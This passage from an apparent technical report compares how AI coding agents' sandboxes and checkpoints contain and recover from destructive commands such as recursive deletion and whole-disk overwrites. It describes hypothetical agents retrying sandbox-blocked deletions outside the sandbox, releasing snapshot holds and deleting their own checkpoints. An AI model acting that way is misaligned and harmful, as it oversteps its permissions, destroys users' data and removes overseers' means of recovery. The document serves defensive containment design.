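| MicroVM, project inside | The guest's files, including the project and the checkpoints | The same, with less chance of recovery |

### What coding agents leave writable

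An agent has to write to the project to do its job, so every product leaves the project exposed. The products differ in which parts of it they protect and which actions the sandbox covers. The defaults below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's sandboxing guide, Zed's *Sandboxing* and the documentation of Cursor, another code editor with an agent.

| Agent | Writable without asking | Git data protected from writes | What can run outside the sandbox |
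|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Workspace and temporary directories | All of `.git` | Tools from other suppliers; commands that the user's rules allow |
| Claude Code | Working directory, a temporary directory, directories the user adds | Hooks and configuration only | Built-in file tools, hooks, tools from other suppliers, commands the user excludes |
| Zed | Open project directories and a temporary location | All Git metadata | Every tool except the terminal and web fetching; the editor itself |
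| Cursor | Workspace and temporary directories | Hooks, configuration and one attributes file | Commands that need full access, after approval |

How much damage `rm -rf /*` does to the web shop depends on how much of the project's Git history the sandbox protects (see the Git column). In Codex or Zed, the command deletes the current files but leaves the history, so the developer can return to the last recorded version. In Claude Code or Cursor, it also deletes most of the history.

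Anthropic says its list is shorter because it has a different aim, which is to cover files that could widen the agent's access, and old versions of the code don't pose that risk. Hooks, for example, are scripts that Git or the agent runs automatically at certain moments, so a command that could edit them could make its own code run outside the sandbox. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, which documents the data company's coding agent, has a similar list of Git hooks, shell start-up files and login settings.

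Protecting all of `.git` prevents sandboxed commands from making commits, because a commit has to write there. In Zed, no approval, however broad, lets a sandboxed command change Git metadata. Either the agent commits its work outside the sandbox or the developer does it. If neither happens, two days of work can build up uncommitted, and the protected history will include only the work before it.

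Claude Code's sandbox can leave a repository's history exposed when the agent works in a worktree, which is an extra working folder attached to the repository. According to Anthropic, the sandbox allows writes to the repository's shared `.git` directory so that the agent can record versions. A bad deletion there can delete history that all the worktrees depend on.

OpenAI's Codex recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control, which is a sensible default because earlier versions of the files probably don't exist. Developers can also add their own protections. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes a project writable but keeps one subfolder read-only, and a similar rule could cover a folder of backups.

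One protective measure itself deletes files. On Linux, Claude Code removes any top-level `HEAD` file, or top-level `objects` or `refs` directory, that appears while a sandboxed command is running, because those names could make Git treat the project folder as a repository with its own settings. A build that puts its output in a new top-level `objects` folder would lose that output.

### When the sandbox doesn't apply

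According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless it is set to exit instead. In the same situation, Zed may also run the command without a sandbox, with a warning in the tool's output, and Codex tries its own helper program.

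Sandbox support varies most on Windows. Codex has a native Windows sandbox. Claude Code doesn't, so users need WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. Zed also depends on WSL and runs commands in the ordinary shell if WSL is missing. Zed's developers warn that when the project is on the Windows drive, a command inside WSL may be able to write outside the approved directories, although they think this is hard to exploit.

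Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox runtime that encloses all of Claude Code, including its file tools, but the same rule can behave differently on macOS and Linux. On macOS, the runtime checks protected paths at each write. On Linux, it builds its list of protected paths once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones later in the session.

A command that the sandbox blocks may still run. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary modes the user sees a prompt, unless a rule they wrote earlier already allows the command. Suppose a developer has allowed every command that begins with `make`, and the agent runs `make clean`, which conventionally deletes build files. Because of a wrong path, the script tries to delete something outside the project, and the sandbox blocks it. The agent takes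 the failure for a sandbox problem and retries outside, where the deletion runs with the developer's full access. Users can switch off these retries, and probably should if they have allowed commands that broadly.

A sandbox also can't stop damage from project files that the developer later runs outside it. Zed and Docker both warn that this can happen when people build the code or open it in an editor. They are concerned about malicious code, but an honest bug can cause damage in the same way. If the agent writes a clean-up script with an empty variable in it and the developer later runs the script in an ordinary terminal, no sandbox limits what it deletes. Docker advises users to review such files as they would a stranger's contribution, and notes that Git's usual listing of changes doesn't include hooks.

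### Settings that reopen the host

The sandbox boundaries discussed so far had their usual settings. A developer can remove much of the protection with a single option, usually to get a tool working.

Shared directories are the most common way for damage to get past the sandbox boundary. If a developer mounts the whole home directory because the project needs one file from it, `rm -rf /*` also deletes any photos stored there. Docker says that its sandboxes reject mounts of common credential directories by default, and that a user can make any other mount read-only so deletions inside it fail. Docker also describes a folder of agent instructions that several sandboxes share, but calls it read-only by default in one passage of its documentation and read-write in another, so the actual setting is worth checking.

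Docker warns that an agent can change a file elsewhere on the laptop if the mounted project contains a hard link to it. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and some package managers create them to avoid storing a library twice. Deleting a linked file does less harm than overwriting it, because `rm` removes only one of the names, while overwriting changes the contents under all of them.

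A privileged container has all the administrator's capabilities and can access the host's devices, including its disks. If an agent in such a container on a Linux laptop names the wrong disk in a write command, it overwrites the laptop's real disk. People use privileged containers to run Docker inside Docker, which Docker associates with automated build systems and rates as only partial isolation. Passing a single physical disk into a container or virtual machine exposes that disk to the same damage. A microVM's separate kernel doesn't prevent this, because the writes still go to the physical disk.

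Access to the container manager, the service on the host that creates and deletes containers, is easier to underestimate. Programs reach it through a socket, a special file for exchanging messages. If the developer mounts Docker's socket into a container, the agent's Docker commands act on the laptop's containers and storage. An agent short of space might then run `docker volume prune --all`, a routine clean-up command, and delete another project's database because the developer had temporarily removed that project's containers. Docker's sandboxes avoid this by running a separate manager inside each microVM. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from using such sockets. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users who need them have to exclude them from it. Anthropic warns that a broad exclusion such as `docker *` covers everything Docker can do.

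Third-party tools can open a similar path. They often run as MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra functions through a common protocol. In Docker's setup, local MCP servers run on the host, outside the microVM, and any containers they start use the host's container manager. A tool that deletes files therefore deletes the host's files, no matter how well the agent's own shell is isolated.

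The sandbox boundary doesn't protect anything that a command can control with cloud credentials, such as resources it can delete through a management interface. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives the general rule that code an agent generates can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including credential files, unless the user lists them for protection. Its network rule usually prevents accidents, because commands need approval for each new destination. Codex goes further and starts with the network off.

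Hiding a credential keeps it from leaking, but doesn't stop a command in the sandbox from using it to do damage. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder and insert the real secret only when a request leaves for an approved service, but a mistaken deletion sent to that service is still a valid request. Docker does much the same for AI services. By default, it also forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys and proves the developer's identity to other machines. The keys stay on the laptop, but any process in the sandbox can use the agent to log in with them.

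OpenAI's hosted version of Codex supplies secrets only while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. That works for installing private packages, but not for an agent managing the web shop's live server, because that agent needs a credential for as long as it works. The remaining limit is what the hosting service allows that credential to do.

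## What does a checkpoint save, and what does it leave out?

A sandbox doesn't protect the agent's own work inside it, and an agent with credentials can still do damage outside it. How much the developer can recover depends on what the last checkpoint saved. In some products a checkpoint saves only the agent's conversation, in others it saves the files the agent has edited, and in others it saves a whole virtual machine with its running programs. Checkpoints differ most in how they treat shell commands. Agents use the shell to delete files, change permissions and overwrite disks, and several popular coding agents don't record changes made that way.

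### Conversation and workflow state

The narrowest checkpoints record only how far the agent has got in its task. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents out of steps, saves an agent's progress after each step so a run can wait for a person's approval or continue after a crash. According to Guo and colleagues, LangChain's checkpoints cover neither the sandbox's files and processes nor remote services. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which software can only sometimes reverse.

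Returning to one of these checkpoints therefore doesn't restore deleted files. It helps after a different failure, such as a harness crash that loses the conversation but not the files.

### Edits made with the agent's own tools

Most coding agents can change a file either by running a shell command or by using an editing tool, which takes a path and some new text. With the editing tool, the harness makes the change itself, so it can easily save the old version first. Claude Code does this and creates one checkpoint per user prompt. According to Anthropic, rewinding to a checkpoint can't undo changes that shell commands made to files.

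That excludes most deletions. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which documents the same feature in the company's kit for building agents, lists the three tools whose changes a checkpoint saves. One writes whole files, one edits parts of files, and one edits notebooks, which mix code and text. None of them deletes files, so an agent will normally delete files with `rm`.

Suppose the agent edits `orders.py` and then deletes a directory of test data with `rm`. Claude Code offers to restore the code because it recorded the edit. Restoring reverts `orders.py` but doesn't bring back the directory, and the developer may not notice. If the agent had run only shell commands since the prompt, the menu wouldn't include the option to restore code, which would at least warn the developer.

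Claude Code also skips symbolic and hard links, and it usually doesn't restore edits made by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task). It keeps file versions for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

Checkpoints in other editors have similar limits. In VS Code, a checkpoint restores the affected workspace files and the chat, but Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that it doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments. In 2025, Cursor described its checkpoints as covering the agent's changes but not the user's own edits. A user of a pre-release version of Cursor reported in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that a rollback undid the main agent's changes but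 not those of its subagents.

What a checkpoint covers can also change between versions of a product. In June 2026, GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, described a rollback of the entire workspace. It undid the effects of shell commands there, but it also undid the user's own edits and deleted any file created since the checkpoint. By September, GitHub described a rollback that restores only the files Copilot changed. It doesn't touch files the user has edited since, skips files over 10 MB, and saves nothing for a turn that changes more than 500 files.

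The September page still includes the outdated warning that a rollback reverts everything, including changes from shell commands. A developer who believes it might let the agent clean up a directory, expecting to be able to undo the result. The narrower design works in folders without Git and doesn't overwrite the user's work, but it is weakest against large deletions.

### A hidden Git copy of the project

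Some agents keep a second Git repository, hidden from the user, and copy the project's files into it at certain moments. Because Git compares whole directories, it records changes made by any program, including deletions from the shell. The timing of these copies mostly determines what a rollback can recover.

Cline, a coding agent that works inside code editors, saves the project after every tool use, including shell commands. Roo Code, a similar agent, saves whenever a task begins, a file changes or a command runs, and its copies record deleted and renamed files. If a command deletes the web shop's source directory, the copy from the previous step still has it.

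Google's Gemini CLI saves less often. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it makes a copy when the user approves a tool that modifies files, such as its file-writing tool. Tabnine documents the same trigger for its agent. Suppose the agent edits `orders.py` at 10:00, generates fifty files with shell commands over the next hour, and then deletes the project with another shell command. Restoring the 10:00 copy brings back the whole project as it was before the edit, but not the fifty files. If the agent hadn't used an editing tool in that session, there would be no new copy to restore. Checkpointing is also off by default in Gemini CLI.

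Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, makes a copy before certain shell commands, including `rm`, `mv`, `dd` and `git reset`. But Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists many conditions:

- The feature is off by default, because most users never roll back and the copies take up space.
- Hermes makes at most one copy per directory per turn, so a deletion late in a long turn can destroy hours of work that the copy doesn't include.
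- It doesn't save the root directory, the home directory, or any directory with more than 50,000 files.
- It leaves out files over 10 MB, and it doesn't capture uncommitted work in a repository nested inside the project.
- The default rollback restores only files that the agent's editing tools wrote and nobody has changed since. To recover files that `rm` deleted and the agent never wrote, the user generally has to ask for a full restore.

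Hermes also makes no checkpoints when its commands run in a container, because the paths then belong to the container, not the host. A developer who moves the agent into a container to protect the laptop therefore gets no checkpoints of the project.

Git records whether a file is executable but not its owner or other permissions, so a hidden copy can't repair a recursive `chown`. These copies also usually leave out files that Git is configured to ignore. In the web shop, those might include the database's files and a file of passwords, which don't belong in the project's history and may exist nowhere else.

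OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, lists changes that its undo doesn't reverse, including those that shell commands make to databases, services, processes, Git state, ignored build output and files outside the active directory. If OpenCode fails to save a copy, it logs the failure and lets the agent continue. Hermes also continues after such a failure, so users of either tool may not discover that a checkpoint is missing until they try to restore it. OpenCode calls its snapshots "a convenience, not a transaction or backup", which fairly describes most checkpoints of this kind.

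### File-system snapshots

A file system such as ZFS can make a copy-on-write snapshot of everything it holds, including ignored files, the project's own Git directory, installed programs, and file owners and permissions. Restoring the snapshot can therefore reverse a recursive `chown` or `chmod` as well as a recursive deletion, whichever program did the damage.

A snapshot of the sandbox's file system doesn't include folders mounted from other file systems. If the web shop's project is on the laptop and the sandbox only mounts it, the snapshot doesn't contain the project. The snapshot also leaves out anything that existed only in memory, so programs have to start again after a rollback.

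A rollback may not restore everything a checkpoint saved. The hosted development service Replit saves the project's files, packages, settings, conversation and database in each checkpoint. But according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and the production database, which real customers use, needs a separate restore. If an agent renames a database column and updates the code to match, a default rollback returns the code to the old name but leaves the new name in the database. Queries that use the column then fail. The default is reasonable, though, because reverting a database also discards whatever people have entered since the checkpoint.

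### Why files and memory must go back together

The same mismatch can occur between files and the programs that use them. CRIU, a Linux tool, can save a running process, including its memory, open files and network connections, and later resume it from the same point. This can restore a half-finished calculation or a program that the agent killed, but only if the files the process was using match their state when it was saved.

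Suppose the web shop has a program that imports orders. A checkpoint at 10:00 saves the program's memory while it is halfway through reading a temporary file, `/tmp/batch-7`. That memory includes the file's name and how far the program has read. At 10:05 the program finishes and deletes the file. If a rollback at 10:20 restores only the memory, the program will try to continue reading a file that no longer exists. CRIU normally reopens files by name, so if the program had the file open at 10:00, the restore will probably fail. If the program had closed the file between reads, the restore will succeed, but the program will fail at its next read.

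Restoring only the files can cause further damage. While the web shop's database runs, it keeps parts of its tables in memory, along with a record of the free space in its files. If a rollback returns the files to their 10:00 state while the database keeps running, its memory still reflects the files as they were at 10:20. The next time the database saves, it may write 10:20 data into the 10:00 files and corrupt tables that were intact in both versions.

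One safe method is to stop the programs, restore the files and start the programs again. Everything that was only in memory is lost. A database then starts as it would after a power cut, which most databases can recover from by reading a log of recent changes. This works only if the snapshot captured all of the database's files at the same instant. The other method is to freeze the programs while saving both files and memory, and later restore both together.

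Neither method ensures that the saved state is good. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent snapshot can still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

### Whole virtual machines

A virtual machine snapshot reverses more damage inside the sandbox than any other kind of checkpoint. It can include the machine's disk, memory and virtual device state. The host takes the snapshot from outside, so it covers the guest's kernel, the relay and the firewall rules as well as the project. A rollback can undo a raw write to the disk, a broken boot entry, a killed relay or a script that has used up every process slot.

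Some products save only the disk, so restoring a checkpoint loses any running programs. Snapshots also leave out folders shared from the laptop, so with Docker's default direct mount, rolling back the microVM wouldn't restore a deleted `orders.py`. Network connections usually don't survive either, because the state of the computer at the other end has changed since the checkpoint.

To recover one file without losing later work, it is often better to open the snapshot separately and copy the file out.

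### Planarian

A sandbox snapshot doesn't include a database or calendar that another company runs. Guo and colleagues compare nine earlier systems, including DeltaBox, E2B and LangChain, and find that none of them fully restores both the sandbox and remote services. Their system, Planarian, combines snapshots of files and memory with a record of how to undo remote changes.

Planarian runs the agent's commands in a container whose files are on ZFS. To make a checkpoint, it waits for any running commands and service requests to finish and holds back new ones. It then freezes the container's processes, saves their memory with CRIU, makes a ZFS snapshot of the files, and notes its position in a log of requests to remote services. Then it lets the processes continue. It treats the checkpoint as valid only if every part succeeded.

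Saving all of a program's memory at every checkpoint would be slow, so CRIU can save only the pieces that the kernel has marked as changed. But restoring a process rewrites all of its memory, so the kernel marks all of it as changed. CRIU would also reject the old checkpoint as a base for the next one, because the restored process appears newer than the checkpoint and could be an unrelated process with the same process ID. Planarian clears the marks before the process resumes and adjusts the checkpoint's recorded time, so the next checkpoint can again save only what has changed.

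For remote services, the agent's requests pass through a proxy, a program that receives each request and forwards it. The proxy works with MCP, a protocol agents use to access outside tools. Guo and colleagues built it for SQL, the usual language for database commands. For each supported command, the proxy saves the rows that the command is about to change, runs the command, and records which rows it affected. The database carries out all three steps or none of them.

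Suppose the agent raises a price in the web shop from 20 to 22 euros and then mistakenly halves it to 11. Planarian saves the old value for each change, first 20 and then 22. A rollback reverses the second change first, setting the price to 22 and then to 20. Reversing the first change first would wrongly leave the price at 22. If the agent also added an order, the rollback deletes it by its recorded number.

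During a rollback, Planarian stops the container, undoes the remote changes, restores the files, and restarts the processes from their saved memory. It leaves the agent's conversation intact and gives the harness a note describing the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that point. According to Guo and colleagues, an agent that sees only the old conversation may rely on effects that no longer exist, while deleting the conversation would remove useful evidence about what went wrong.

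#### What the tests measured

To measure how much Planarian slows tasks down, Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's tool calls and replayed them with and without Planarian, because a live agent behaves differently each time. On nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Planarian added 1% to the completion time when it saved a checkpoint after every tool call. It added less than 3% on 16 build and configuration tasks and 3% on 50 tasks with a remote database. Full checkpoints of processes and files, which they tested on the tasks without a database, added 20% to the administration tasks and 59% to the build tasks.

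Planarian's overhead is low partly because it saves checkpoints while the model is generating its next request. A faster model would leave less time for this.

The replays of the administration and database tasks included a rollback, but Guo and colleagues report how long the runs took, not whether every file, process and database row was restored correctly. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) after each restoration, and lets the model act only if the checks pass.

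Guo and colleagues also let a game-playing agent roll back after losing. It scored 15 times as high in Mario as an agent without checkpoints, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain came from the checkpoints' effect on the games' timing, since scores also rose somewhat when the agent had checkpoints but couldn't roll back. These results are some evidence that restored programs keep working, but losing a game is a mild form of damage.

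Guo and colleagues report no test in which a command deletes the system's programs, fills the disk or otherwise damages the container. A rollback, like a checkpoint, waits for running commands to finish, so a command that never returns could delay the rollback, a possibility worth testing.

The proxy also covers only requests that pass through it. If the agent has a database password and network access, it can send requests to the database directly from the shell. Those requests wouldn't appear in the log, and a rollback wouldn't reverse them.

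### When compensation is impossible

A compensating action needs an operation that offsets the original one and enough saved information to perform that operation. Both are available for a changed price. For other actions, the service may offer no such operation, or only an imperfect one. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and a booked ticket compensable because the buyer can cancel it for a fee. They class a settled payment and the deletion of unique data with no backup as irreversible.

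Deleting a volume through a hosting service's management interface can be irreversible. The service can create a new volume of the same size, but it will be empty. An action can also become irreversible over time. For example, an order that the shop could have cancelled at noon may have shipped by evening.

If Planarian can't compensate for a request, it rejects the request before it runs. This rule protects the guarantee, but it prevents an agent from doing a job that requires sending emails or shipping parcels. Other systems hold back external actions until the agent has finished a group of steps, so that it can still cancel them. Guo and colleagues note that this doesn't help with effects the system has already released.

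### Doing the same thing twice

A rollback can cause new damage if the agent repeats an action it has already taken outside the restored environment. Suppose the agent refunds a customer at 10:10 and breaks the project at 10:15. The developer restores the files and the conversation from 10:00. The conversation no longer mentions the refund, so the agent issues it again. Gemini CLI restores the conversation and then proposes the original tool call again, though the user can decline it. Keeping the conversation, as Planarian does, makes a repeated action less likely because the agent can still see what it did.

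Resuming from a workflow checkpoint can repeat completed actions even when the model makes no mistake. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks that save an agent's progress, using fixed scripts instead of a language model. According to CrewAI's documentation, it resumes "without re-running completed work", but the tested version ran completed steps again and repeated their outside effects. LangGraph avoided repeats after a pause for approval but repeated recorded work after Khan killed the process. When several LangGraph processes resumed the same paused run at once, each could carry out an action that a person had approved only once. Khan makes no claim about how often such failures occur in practice.

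A user reported a similar problem on Cursor's forum in August 2026. According to the report's title, a chat returned to an old snapshot after the computer had been asleep and "would replay already-executed actions".

A common defence is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. The repeated request must carry the same key, so the system has to store the key somewhere the rollback doesn't erase.

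### Coverage by class of damage

The table applies only if the checkpoint has survived and there is a working disk to restore it to. "Edited files" are those the agent changed with its own editing tool. The three columns on the right don't include folders mounted from elsewhere, because snapshots of a file system, container or virtual machine leave them out.

| Class of damage | Conversation | Edited files | Hidden Git copy | File-system snapshot | Files and process memory | Whole virtual machine |
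|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion | No | Edited files at most | Project files, except ignored or oversized ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership or permission change | No | No | Only whether a file is executable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw write, reformatting or discard | No | Edited files at most | Project files, with the same exceptions | The files | The files and running programs | Yes |
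| Boot settings and firmware variables | No | No | No | Boot files, if covered | Boot files, if covered | Yes, if it includes the virtual firmware |
| Stopping the relay or cutting the network | No | No | No | No, though a restart may help | Usually | Yes |
| Exhaustion | No | No | No | Disk space only | Usually | Yes |
| Deleting history, snapshots or backups | No | No | No | Those stored as files on that file system | Those stored as files on that file system | Those on its disk |
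| Deletion through a management interface | No | Edited files at most | The sandbox's project files | The sandbox's files | The sandbox's files and programs | The sandbox, but no other machine |
| Changes at outside services | No | No | No | No | Only with compensating actions, as in Planarian | No |

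## Can the same command destroy the checkpoints?

A command can destroy a checkpoint if its issuer has authority over the recovery store, where checkpoints are kept, or over the restore path. Authority means everything the issuer can change, on purpose or by mistake, with its account, credentials and connections. The agent in the running example is an administrator in its virtual machine, so it has authority over the whole virtual disk, including the checkpoint directory. A checkpoint that must survive any command from this agent has to be kept where the agent has no authority, and so do the programs that restore it.

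Many accidents are too narrow to need this much protection. If the agent deletes only the project directory, a checkpoint in the directory next to it is enough. Some coding agents keep hidden Git copies that work this way. But a deletion from the root directory or a raw write to the disk would destroy that checkpoint too.

### A whole-disk overwrite, traced twice

Suppose the system saves a checkpoint of the web shop's machine at 10:00. At 10:20 the agent mistakenly overwrites the whole disk with `dd`, which takes about 43 seconds at 500 MB per second.

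In the first version of this accident, the host keeps the checkpoint beneath the virtual disk. At 10:00 the host stops writing to the disk's file, now called the base, and sends all later writes to a new, empty file called an overlay. When the guest reads a block, the hypervisor checks the overlay first, then the base if the overlay has no newer version. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, works this way. After a snapshot, according to Eric Blake of Red Hat, it has the original disk file open read-only and can write only to the overlay. The host can make more checkpoints by adding overlays. In a chain of four files, according to QEMU's *Live Block Device Operations*, the first holds the guest's state from the moment the host created the second.

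The overwrite reaches block 70,000, where `orders.py` begins, after about 0.6 seconds. The guest can no longer read the file, but the old contents are still in the base. After 43 seconds the overlay has grown to about 20 GiB, the base is unchanged, and `dd` reports success. The guest may crash soon afterwards, which would also stop the relay, but the rollback needs neither. The host stops the machine, discards the overlay, puts an empty one on top of the base and restarts the machine. The shop returns to its 10:00 state and loses twenty minutes of work. No write to the virtual disk could have damaged the checkpoint, because the guest has no block number that refers to the base.

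In the second version, the checkpoint is in a directory on the virtual disk, and its data begins at block 2,000,000. The overwrite destroys `orders.py` and much of the file system's map within the first second, but takes about 16 seconds to reach the checkpoint's data. Until then, the helper program might still be able to read some of the checkpoint if the kernel has the right directory entries in memory, but it would have to restore the files onto the disk that `dd` is overwriting. The harness wouldn't request a restore before then anyway, because it is waiting for `dd` to finish. When `dd` finishes, both the project and the checkpoint are gone.

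If the host happened to pause the machine in those 16 seconds, a specialist could search the disk file for the checkpoint's data, though they might not recover all of it. The checkpoint was recent and covered everything that mattered, but it was on the disk that the agent overwrote.

### Distance and authority

Moving the checkpoints to another disk protects them only if the agent can't write to that disk. Checkpoints on a second virtual disk attached to the web shop's machine would have survived this particular `dd`. But a deletion from the root directory would erase them if that disk were mounted, and a raw write could overwrite them if the agent named the disk by mistake.

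An agent can sometimes delete checkpoints even when they are stored remotely. If a configuration file in the project contains a credential that can delete the remote copies, a single request from the sandbox can remove them. If a hosting service deletes a volume's backups along with the volume, a credential that can delete the volume can also delete its backups, even if the data is stored in several locations.

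A checkpoint system can also be close to the agent but out of its reach. In Fly.io's Sprites, the checkpoint service runs outside the inner container that holds the user's code, so an administrator in the container can't normally stop it. A setting that gave the container access to the machine's disks would weaken this protection.

LVM, the usual Linux system for dividing disks into volumes, shows how near a store can be to the data it protects. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Device-mapper snapshot support*, an administrator creates a 1 GiB volume and a snapshot with a 100 MiB store. Both are on the same partition. The volume starts at sector 384 and is 2,097,152 sectors long, and the store starts at sector 2,097,536, which is the very next one. (A sector here is 512 bytes.)

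The effect of a raw write in this example depends on which device the agent names. If it names the volume, the kernel saves the old data to the store before each change, so the snapshot works as intended until the store is full. If it names the partition, the write bypasses LVM, so the kernel saves nothing, and the write destroys the volume and then continues into the store.

An administrator can also delete LVM snapshots with LVM's own `lvremove` command. *Is it possible to invalidate snapshots other than by overfilling?* (Rob, 2008) describes a backup script that creates a snapshot and removes any old one still in the way. On that system, removing a damaged snapshot triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Scripts commonly delete snapshots after using them because snapshots take up space, and an agent short of disk space could delete them for the same reason.

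ZFS has similar commands. Its rollback command normally goes back only to the latest snapshot, and an option that lets it go back further destroys the newer snapshots. An agent that rolls back too far while trying to repair a mistake can therefore delete the checkpoint it should have used. Planarian's ZFS snapshots are safe from the agent only if the agent's container can't run these commands on the host's storage.

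LVM and ZFS both offer some protection against accidental deletion. `lvremove` asks for confirmation before it removes a volume in use, and ZFS lets an administrator put a hold on a snapshot, which blocks its deletion until somebody releases the hold. These measures do little to stop an agent with administrator rights that has decided the snapshot is disposable, because it can confirm the removal or release the hold with one more command.

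### Keeping the restore path out of reach

Checkpoints can survive a destructive command but become unusable because the command destroyed something needed to restore them. Suppose the web shop encrypts its checkpoints and uploads them to a service that refuses all deletions, but keeps the only copy of the encryption key in a settings file on the virtual disk. Overwriting the disk destroys the key, so the checkpoints remain intact but nobody can read them.

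A destructive command can also leave the checkpoints intact but unusable if the host stores them and relies on the guest to restore them. If the rollback command goes through the relay, anything that kills the relay also blocks the rollback. Deleting the guest's system programs would also block the rollback if it depended on one of them, such as the program that unpacks the saved files.

gVisor, a container sandbox with its own layer between programs and the host's kernel, has a restore path largely outside the sandbox. According to gVisor's *Filesystem Snapshots*, the operator saves the files with the `runsc` command and chooses where to put the image. The command runs on the host, so the agent can't stop it by breaking programs in the container. By default it saves only the changes to the container's root file system, and it shuts the sandbox down afterwards unless the operator asks it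 not to. The operator can still undo the separation by choosing an image folder that the sandbox mounts with write access, since the agent could then delete the image like any other file.

Merging overlays can also destroy a checkpoint on the host. Long chains of overlays slow down reading, so hosts sometimes merge an overlay into its base. Blake describes the QEMU command for this, after which the original file is writable again. If a scheduled clean-up on the host merges the web shop's overlay after the agent has corrupted the price table, it copies the corrupted table into the base, even though the agent itself had no authority over the base.

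### DeltaBox

DeltaBox, the research sandbox from Dong and colleagues, is a useful test of this argument because it keeps nearly all of its recovery machinery inside the guest. It does so because it is built for agents that search by trial and error. An agent looking for a bug fix, for example, may try one change, return to an earlier state, and try another, dozens of times. This kind of search needs very fast rollbacks, but it doesn't need checkpoints that survive the loss of the disk.

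DeltaBox runs in a microVM on Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines. A controller on the host requests checkpoints and rollbacks, and a helper inside the guest, the Guest State Daemon, carries them out. Dong and colleagues keep the host out of the steps that the agent has to wait for.

A checkpoint saves files and running programs together. Saving the files means freezing the current layer and adding a new one, which takes 0.07 ms because the kernel changes only its list of layers. To save the programs, the agent's process duplicates itself with `fork`, the standard Linux call for creating a process. The original stops and stays in memory as a template while the duplicate continues the work. Duplication is quick because the two share memory and copy a page only when one of them changes it (copy-on-write). CRIU also writes an image of the process in the background in case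 the template is lost.

To roll back, the daemon kills the current process, restores the earlier list of layers, and forks a new process from the template. The new process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint. Templates take up memory, so DeltaBox keeps a limited number and discards the least recently used. If a checkpoint's template has been discarded, the daemon rebuilds the process from CRIU's image, which takes 9.29 ms on average, compared with 1.86 ms from a template.

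A template with open network connections would cause problems, because two copies of a process can't both keep using the same connection to a server. DeltaBox therefore uses a separate program in the sandbox to handle the connection to the language model. DeltaBox doesn't undo anything the agent has done over the network.

The host keeps an index that records each checkpoint's number, its parent, and the paths to its layers and process image. The layers are on the guest's root disk. In the current version of the paper, the process images are there too, but in an earlier version they were in a file system held in the guest's memory. DeltaBox covers only the repository it manages, so a rollback doesn't restore system programs or other files outside it.

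#### If a command damaged DeltaBox's disk

Dong and colleagues report no test of whether the same command can destroy the checkpoints, so the rest is inference from the design. Overwriting the guest's root disk would destroy the live files, the file layers, and any process images stored there. The host's index would survive, but its paths would point to data that no longer exists.

The templates might survive for a while because they are in memory. The daemon might also still be running, and it could start a process from a template within milliseconds. But the restored process's files would be damaged or missing. Switching layers doesn't read or check file contents, so the daemon could even report a successful rollback if the kernel still had the relevant directories in memory. Restarting the guest would then clear the templates and leave nothing to restore.

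Smaller mistakes could also disable it. The templates are copies of the agent's process, so if that process is a Python program, a command that forcibly kills every Python process would probably kill the templates too, though CRIU's images would still be available. If the command killed the daemon, the layers and images would remain on the disk, but the host would have no working program inside the guest to restore them.

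Ordinary deletion can also destroy file layers. DeltaBox extends overlayfs, a Linux file system that shows several directory trees as one. According to the Linux kernel documentation, these trees can all be in the same underlying file system. A frozen layer is read-only through overlayfs, but an administrator who can reach the underlying directory can delete its contents. Whether a deletion from the root directory would reach the layers depends on which directories the agent can see.

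Whether the same command can destroy the checkpoints also depends on the agent's rights, which the paper doesn't specify. If the agent runs under an ordinary account, file permissions can block its access to the layers, the daemon and the raw disk. That would separate the agent from the checkpoints inside a single guest, but only if the agent never needs administrator rights, and agents often need them to install software.

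DeltaBox handles some failures carefully. If CRIU can't save a process, DeltaBox also cancels the file part of the checkpoint, so no partial checkpoint remains. Its file layers passed all 61 checks in a test suite, including checks on files deleted while still open. These results are good evidence that rollback works on a healthy disk, which is what the system was built for.

### What separation costs

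Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with systems that save and restore a whole virtual machine, including E2B and Tencent's CubeSandbox. They ran both on their own machines and replayed recorded searches for bug fixes in real software projects. The table gives average times in milliseconds. The last row is for a combination they built from existing parts.

| System | What a rollback replaces | Checkpoint | Restore |
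|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Files and processes in a running guest | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| E2B | The whole virtual machine | 1,072 | 424.7 |
| CubeSandbox | The whole virtual machine | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| Firecracker's incremental snapshots with a separate disk layer | The whole virtual machine | 647.9 | 2,568 |

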